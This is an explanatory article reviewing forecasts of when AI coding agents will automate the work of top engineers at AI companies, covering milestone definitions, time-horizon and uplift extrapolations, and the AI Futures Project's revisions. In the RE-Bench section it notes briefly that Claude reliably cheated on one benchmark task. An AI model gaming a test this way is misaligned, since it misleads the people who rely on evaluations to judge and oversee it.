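# When AI will match the best software engineers: forecasts from 2027 to the mid-2030s and the tasks that decide between them

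## What counts as a superhuman coder, and what dates forecasters give

AI coding agents are programs that use large language models to write software with little supervision. An agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Since 2025, several forecasters have tried to predict when such agents will do all the coding work of the best engineers at a leading AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Their forecasts range from 2027 to the mid-2030s. The date matters beyond the software industry because those engineers build the next generation of AI, so forecasters mostly expect AI research to speed up once machines do the coding.

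Many of the dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group centered on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The group became known through the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Other dates come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and from professional forecasters and independent writers. The dates do not all refer to the same event.

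### Four milestones

The easiest of the four milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a leading AI company has an AC when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition depends on the company's overall output, so an AI could probably meet it while still being worse than the best engineer at some tasks, provided it did all of them well enough for the company to manage without human coders.

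A superhuman coder (SC) is somewhat stronger. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. It must be cheap enough that the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and fast enough that each agent finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the best engineer. For a company with 100 research engineers, that means 3,000 agents doing the work of 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents must also cover every researcher's specialty. The definition doesn't require an SC to decide which experiments to run, only to implement them.

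A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes those choices too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, including law, medicine, and programming. People disagree about how far it is beyond SAR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often see a bottleneck between SAR and TED-AI, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields.

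People who agree can seem to disagree if they don't say which milestone they mean. Suppose two engineers both expect AC in early 2028, SC at the end of that year, SAR in 2030 and TED-AI in 2032. When asked when AI will match the best people at an AI company, one has AC in mind and answers 2028. The other thinks a real match has to include judgment about what to build, which is closer to SAR, and answers 2030.

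The speed and cost conditions of SC alone can shift a forecast date. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated separately how long it would take to go from an AI that does the whole job at human cost and speed to one that meets the thirtyfold conditions. Lifland's median was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% range from one month to four years. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months.

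Wording has had far larger effects on the forecasts of people who have thought less about the subject. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar confusion in the debate of November 2026, when people used "timelines" for anything from the arrival of a capability to the moment when humans can no longer change course.

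### What forecasters measure

Forecasters predict when AI will reach these milestones from quantities they can estimate today. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. Lifland and Jurkovic started from METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of early 2025, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. This means it succeeded about four times in five on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. A model's 50% horizon is longer, because models fail more often on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is the more natural guide to full automation, since a company could hardly replace its engineers with an agent that fails half its tasks.

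Forecasters have to judge how long a horizon AC requires. Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Forecasters also need a growth rate for the horizon, which they usually express as a doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the forecast date is earlier.

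Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human engineers' coding, is closer to what the milestones describe. At 2x, an engineer finishes a week's coding in half a week. Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026, which were 2x at that time and 20x when AC arrives.

Uplift is different from the pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. Engineers who code twice as fast do not double the pace, because research also needs experiment compute (the computing power that runs research experiments, as distinct from the final training run of a new model), and faster coding does not increase the supply of chips. A given increase in the overall pace is therefore more significant than the same increase in coding speed.

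To measure the AI's own ability, forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the current level in its model at 161 points, growing by 15 points a year. The same model is based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the computation doubles effective compute, even without more chips. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points in the model, so forecasters can convert between the two.

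SAR differs from AC mainly in research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company, although their definition of SC does not require it.

A holdout task is one that AI still does worse than people after it has taken over most of the surrounding work. Forecasting models differ on whether such tasks last. Thomas Kwa used deliberately conservative assumptions in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. In his model, automation of AI research and development approaches 100% but never reaches it, so he forecasts when it will reach 99%. The AI Futures Project instead assumes that AI eventually does every coding task.

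In December 2026 coding agents already make a large difference inside the leading companies, though how large is in dispute. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland and colleagues report. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff put the speedup of their own work at 12x. Tadepalli finds speedups of that order implausible and sets a survey by OpenAI against them. The median researcher there would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model; from answers like these Tadepalli calculates a speedup of about 1.3x. OpenAI's question has nearly the same form as the AC test, which makes the answer informative. Forty per cent of a team is a lot to pay for newer models, but AC would mean giving up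 all the human coders. (The comparison is with an older AI and not with none, so it understates what AI as a whole is worth to these researchers.)

### Medians, most likely years and conditions

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The most likely single year, or mode, can be much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives SC a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the chances add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. Forecasts of AI milestones nearly always have this lopsided shape, because they can't extend into the past but can stretch far into the future.

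In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title for a median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote the scenario, had a later median and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

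A date also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the rest of the world. The SC forecasts of April 2025 assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The supporting documents for the AI Futures Project's next forecasts implied an allowance for political slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks regulation or a voluntary pause is likely can therefore accept the newer dates and still expect AI to reach the milestone later.

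### The forecasts

In the table, a range in brackets runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster gives the event an 80% chance of falling inside it.

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Median date | Conditions and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Astral Codex Ten | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Most likely year: 2027 |
| Jurkovic, in Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | SC | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | No catastrophe, slowdown or major supply disruption |
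| Lifland, in Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | SC | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | As for Jurkovic |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters), in Lifland and Jurkovic | April 2025 | SC | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | As for Jurkovic |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AC | Mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
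| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research and development | Mid- to late 2032 | Current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AC | Mid-2030 | No settled assumption about slowdowns |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | AC | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | As fast as technically feasible |
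| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | AC | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | AC | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | As fast as technically feasible |
| All authors, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | "Likely" during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| All authors, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
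| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; probably close by the end of 2028 | Nobody acts to slow development |

Forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Between April and December 2025, Lifland's median went from 2030 to mid-2032, even though the milestone changed from SC to the easier AC. The main reason was a new model in which AI helps AI research much less before coding is fully automatic. During 2026, the median moved about two and a half years earlier.

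The three AC forecasts of August 2026 differ less about how soon AC could arrive than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 10th percentiles are only five months apart, and their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Both thought that AC could well arrive in 2027, but they disagreed about how long it might take if it did not. A forecaster who takes unknown obstacles more seriously will have a later median for that reason alone.

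Kwa's date of 2032 is close to the one Lifland gave in December 2025, but it is for a more demanding milestone. Kwa's milestone covers nearly all of AI research and development, including planning experiments, while AC covers only coding. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. Kwa defends a looser claim, that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

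The November 2026 forecast marks the sharpest shift in the table, though the change of milestone makes it harder to see. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, everyone in the group thought it likely to arrive in 2027, and the largest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. An AI that can replace a company's whole research staff can also do the coding, so anyone who expects SAR in 2027 should also expect full coding automation by the end of that year.

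## The case for 2027

Forecasters who expect full coding automation as early as 2027 think AI companies will automate programming before most other skilled work, because it is easier to train models to program and the companies gain more from it.

### Why coding would come first

A computer can check much of a programmer's work in seconds with automated tests, which don't exist for legal briefs or marketing plans. This matters because companies train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Human experts would be far too slow and expensive to grade millions of attempts, but an automated test costs almost nothing to run.

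Programmers have also published enormous amounts of code that models can train on, often with its tests and a record of every change. A company can restore a bug that someone once fixed, ask the model to fix it, and run the project's tests on the answer.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's test suite. The author had expected a factor of about four, and now finds well over 100 plausible. On tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' internal work, however, the horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. A model with a 16-hour horizon on that suite would therefore have a horizon of about two months of work on easily verified tasks, but only five to eight hours on typical internal ones. How soon AI can do the whole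 job depends on how much of the remaining work companies can turn into tasks that a test can check.

AI companies also use their own coding agents all day, so they find failures quickly, and customers pay well for improvements. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project put the figure above $2.5 billion.

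Finally, better coding agents help produce even better ones, because AI researchers need a lot of code to run the experiments that lead to the next model. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of *AI 2027*, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026 and become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same logic to METR's findings at Anthropic and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

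The argument is stronger for coding than for research as a whole. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. In a reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that everyone agrees fully automated AI research needs skills other than coding. People who forecast early dates tend to think either that automated coders will quickly help to build AI with those skills, or that AI good enough to automate coding will already be fairly close to having them.

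### Extending the trend in task length

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used this argument to forecast dates. The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need and extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon.

The forecast starts from Claude Sonnet 3.7's time horizon of 15 minutes and assumes that it doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months. In METR's data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The 4.5-month estimate is a compromise between the slower long-term trend and the faster recent one, which is based on few data points.

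They disagreed about the horizon an SC would need. Lifland guessed that it would have to handle real tasks that take the best people about six months. But METR's tasks are easier than real work because they come with clear feedback, and METR timed people who were competent but weren't the best in the world and didn't know the code beforehand. Lifland therefore put the requirement at ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The people who took METR's tests had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

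These durations are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Going from 15 minutes to ten years is an 80,000-fold increase, or a little over 16 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend reaches ten years in spring 2031. It reaches Jurkovic's month and a half after about ten doublings, in late 2028.

Neither of these dates is in 2027, and the forecast reached that year only by assuming acceleration. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, AI would reach Lifland's ten-year task length in about three years instead of six, and Jurkovic's month and a half in August 2027. The simulation also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. The forecasters added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies'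 internal models are better than their released ones. Both got a median of 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

The case for 2027 depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 45 months. AI would pass every finite horizon by the end of 2028, so whether the requirement is ten years or 1,200 years would hardly affect the date.

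### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps, because it explicitly accounts for the ways real work is harder than a test. The method starts from RE-Bench, a set of numerically scored research-engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. The median score for people was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, reached roughly 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the highest-scoring one.

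The forecasters used five of the seven tasks. Claude reliably cheated on one of the two they left out. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached that level in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% range for saturation ended in November 2026, while Lifland's and FutureSearch's extended to January 2031.

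An AI that saturates RE-Bench can still be far from an SC, because the tasks are short, need little background knowledge and let the agent check its score at any time. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps, defined a milestone for each, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. In the table, each milestone adds to the requirements of those above it, and brackets give 80% ranges.

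| Gap | What the AI can do once it has closed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code, with 80% success | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Engineering complexity | Larger changes, across files that total more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
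| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
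| Other gaps | Whatever else an SC turns out to need | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough and probably too low, because the ranges extend much further up than down, but they show where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch allowed less time for the time horizon than either of the others and more for every other gap, so its later date comes entirely from those other gaps. The largest difference is over feedback loops, for which FutureSearch allowed a year more than Lifland.

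Jurkovic had some data on that gap. METR had sorted its tasks into tidier and messier ones, and messy tasks tend to give poor feedback. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, the best model of early 2025 had only reached the level on messy tasks that earlier models had passed on tidy tasks 15 months before. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more representative, and expected the gap to have partly closed by the time AI could handle month-long projects. Lifland also thought that skill at long tasks should carry over to vague ones, but had repeatedly seen AI improve faster on easily scored benchmarks than in real use, so Lifland's range for this gap runs to 45 months.

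To convert these months into calendar time, the forecasters assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI would speed up the algorithmic half by 5% to 60% when it saturated RE-Bench. By the time SC arrived, AI would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. With Lifland's numbers, 42.5 months of progress would take a little over two years. The full simulation gave median arrival dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

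Later corrections mostly delayed these dates. In May 2025 Lifland improved the treatment of diminishing returns in software research, among other changes. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon-extension method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error in how the simulation raised the speedup on the way to SC. In one example the speedup should have been 1.87x at the halfway point, but the code produced 3.06x. The error had made the median about nine months too early. Lifland had also mistakenly estimated cost and speed at 6.9 months instead of between nine months and almost two years. After the May corrections, 2027 was still the most likely single year in the time-horizon-extension model and about as likely as 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, but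 the medians no longer supported 2027.

### How the scenario's predictions have held up

Another way to forecast is to compare the predictions in *AI 2027* with events, then stretch or compress the rest of its timeline to fit. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the group wrote the scenario because people who talked about an AI takeover weren't working through what it would look like. The scenario therefore contains many predictions with specific dates. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but without intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers the lack of intermediate steps unfortunate and the prediction unlikely to come true.

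In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the scenario's quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results were uneven:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.
- METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. Against the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error, the figure was 0.66.
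- OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had such valuations in June.

The scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. If coding automation comes at the start of that year, 21 months after publication, then at 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

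By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The increase may not all reflect faster progress, because the group had dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and AI had fallen far behind at least one of those. The scenario was also less accurate about mid-2026 than about the start of the year. For example, the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted.

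The strongest objection to these grades comes from Second Thoughts, which argued that uplift, the speedup of AI research by AI, is the most important part of the forecast because the explosion depends on it. Uplift was also the measure furthest behind, at 17%. On this view, the overall 65% mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction, which can increase without AI becoming much more useful.

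Kokotajlo replied that the 17% came mostly from a changed estimate of the starting point. Suppose the group believed in April 2025 that uplift was 1.3x and predicted that it would reach 1.6x a year later. Suppose it then decided that the true figures were 1.05x at the start and 1.35x a year later. Uplift would have risen by the predicted 0.3, but measured from the old starting point it would have risen by only 0.05, which is 17% of the prediction. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade compares two educated guesses.

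Kokotajlo's reply doesn't end the argument, because a lower starting point delays the predicted milestones even if growth is as fast as predicted. For instance, if the gain from AI doubles every five months, a starting gain half as large as the group had believed delays every later milestone by five months.

### The forecast of November 2026

In November 2026, AI-driven acceleration, the measure that had lagged furthest behind *AI 2027*, appeared to be five months ahead of it. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7x. (On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is about 1.74x.) They published their forecast of a SAR in 2027 on 10 November, within days of METR's report, and supported it with several extrapolations.

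One of them extends the speedup that staff report for their own work. The group had used the same approach for coding in August, with a simple formula:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's August estimates were 2x uplift, a doubling time of five months, and 20x uplift at AC. With these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to double a little over four times, and AC arrives in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested faster growth, from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, being above the company's long-term trend, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves AC to November 2027.

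The November version of this extrapolation gives a SAR for all research labor in mid-2028, the latest date of the set. It leaves out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, and including that would make the date earlier. But employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and correcting for that would make it later.

Another extrapolation uses Anthropic's own measure of automation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the 26 percent figure in September, along with other measures of the pace of AI development. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), describes the method. Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model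 rated each kind on Epoch AI's proposed scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

"Leads" means that the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, but none of the work had reached full autonomy. An S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% would reach 99% around June 2027. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the levels more fully and got a SAR in late 2027. That seems a reasonable reading of the trend, but the data cover only six months, and Claude was rating its own work. The share also doesn't weight tasks by importance, and the last few percent may be the hardest to automate.

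The group also looked at how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research uplift. AI's usefulness has recently grown much faster than its score, so each point must now multiply uplift by a larger factor than before. If that factor keeps growing linearly, SAR arrives in December 2027, assuming the self-reported figures are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful speedup until a year ago, the factor must have grown faster to reach today's level, and the date becomes July 2027.

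A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a SAR in 2027. It assumes a software-only singularity, in which better AI software helps produce still better software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. A linear extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, the group's existing simulation, which runs many possible futures with different values for the uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7x in November 2026, and the median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, because in most of the runs that matched the November figure, the speedup had grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

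February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. In the group's previous forecasts, run less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. A surprise that large is evidence against the model as well as for its fastest runs. If a structural mistake made the model underestimate today's speedup, the surviving runs may only be those in which extreme parameter values happened to compensate, and their later course would mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error, but described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecast is less extreme than the filtered model's.

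The other extrapolations agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all of them rely on evidence from Anthropic's staff, Claude's ratings of its work or METR's investigation at Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress has a cause other than AI doing the research, most of the dates will be too early. Tadepalli thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply be getting the boost from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got in 2024.

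METR's estimate is also very uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. If the true figure were 1.3x, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2x, no more than Lifland and colleagues assumed for May.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier, in what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own pace, so part of November's shift was people catching up on it. Small differences in the rate of acceleration also lead to large differences in the date. In the simple uplift formula, changing the doubling time by six weeks moved AC by half a year.

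## The case for 2028 to 2032

Forecasters who expect full coding automation between 2028 and 2032 mostly accept the trends behind the case for 2027. But they think AI will speed up research only modestly until it can do nearly all coding, and that growth in chips and staff will slow as the decade goes on. The AI Futures Project held this view from December 2025 until November 2026. Six of the seven median forecasts it published in that time for the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) fall between 2028 and 2032.

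### How the AI Futures Model works

The project's forecasts come mainly from its simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which AI's abilities depend on effective compute (training compute times software efficiency). The forecasters enter the growth of computing power by hand, but the simulation calculates software efficiency because it depends on research, some of which AI does.

People and AI agents write the code for experiments, and the company runs as many experiments as its chips allow. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. What it learns makes the software more efficient, so the next AI has more effective compute behind it, does more of the coding and has better taste. Progress also gets harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In most of the simulated futures, software contributes more than chips to progress toward human-level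 AI.

The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages, the first of which ends with AC. In the December 2025 version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC needs, then extends METR's trend to that point to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The simulation then finds the date when effective compute reaches that level. The definition of AC is more exact here than in the forecasts. Without human help, and using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, AC must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI.

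The second stage runs from AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). By then, faster coding helps less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. The length of this stage therefore depends largely on how good the AI's research taste is when AC arrives and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage AI does all the research. Better AI gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, the second effect was stronger, so each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved. But in 38% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, so progress kept accelerating even without more chips.

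### Why the date moved from 2027 to 2031

With Lifland's median settings, the time-horizon method of April 2025 gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC), assuming superexponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. (With plain exponential growth the old method gave September 2028, so the difference was between three and five years.)

About two of the five years came from expecting AI to help less with research before SC arrives. The old method did not properly account for diminishing returns. It implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose instead that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If AI permanently doubles the company's research effort, efficiency will be at most twice what it would otherwise have been, a lead of about five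 months. Under the old assumption, the company's lead would grow by a year every year.

The old method also overestimated the speedup from partial automation. It gave an AI halfway to SC half of SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale, so if SC made research nine times as fast, the halfway AI would already make it three times as fast. The speedups before SC are much lower in the new model. About half of this difference comes from the programming error that the forecasters disclosed in December 2025, and the rest comes from a more cautious method.

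Slower projected growth in the leading company's chips and staff added about a year to the forecast. Counting experiment compute as an input to software research added about another year, because the old model had counted only labor. New parameter estimates added the remaining year, 0.6 of it because AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected.

Most of the shift therefore came from changes to the model, and little from new evidence about AI, which is a reason to doubt any single year the model gives. If METR's November 2026 estimate is right and AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7x, the project had probably cut the speedups before AC too much, and that cut was the largest single reason for its later date.

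### From December 2025 to April 2026

The forecasters adjusted the model's output. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 for two reasons. The first was that the model might contain mistakes. In April 2025, Lifland had forecast SC for 2030 when the later of the two models gave December 2028, and had since come to think that 2030 looked more accurate. The second was that the model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms, but companies may find data harder to get, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

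Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range in both directions, though the later dates clashed with his intuition that AC couldn't be more than five years away. Time horizons had been growing faster since 2024, and he thought this was most likely because companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep scaling it at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected a slowdown within a year or two. He also thought current AI might fall short at learning continuously on the job and learning from little data, but he doubted that it needed to close either gap to speed up research dramatically.

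In the same post, Kokotajlo listed what would justify an earlier date, including continued fast growth in time horizons and AI revenue that at least quadrupled in 2026. By April 2026 the slowdown hadn't come. Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and the newest models were still on the fast trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

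Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for AC from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, which removed about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each takes four months. Together the changes moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies, who had predicted automated research even sooner than the project did, were standing by their predictions.

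### The uplift method

Time horizons are hard to use for forecasting AC because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about superexponential growth in time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to forecast AC, based on coding uplift and revenue.

The simplest version of the uplift method is the growth formula from the case for 2027. Rearranged, it gives the wait until the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) reaches the level of an AC:

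months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

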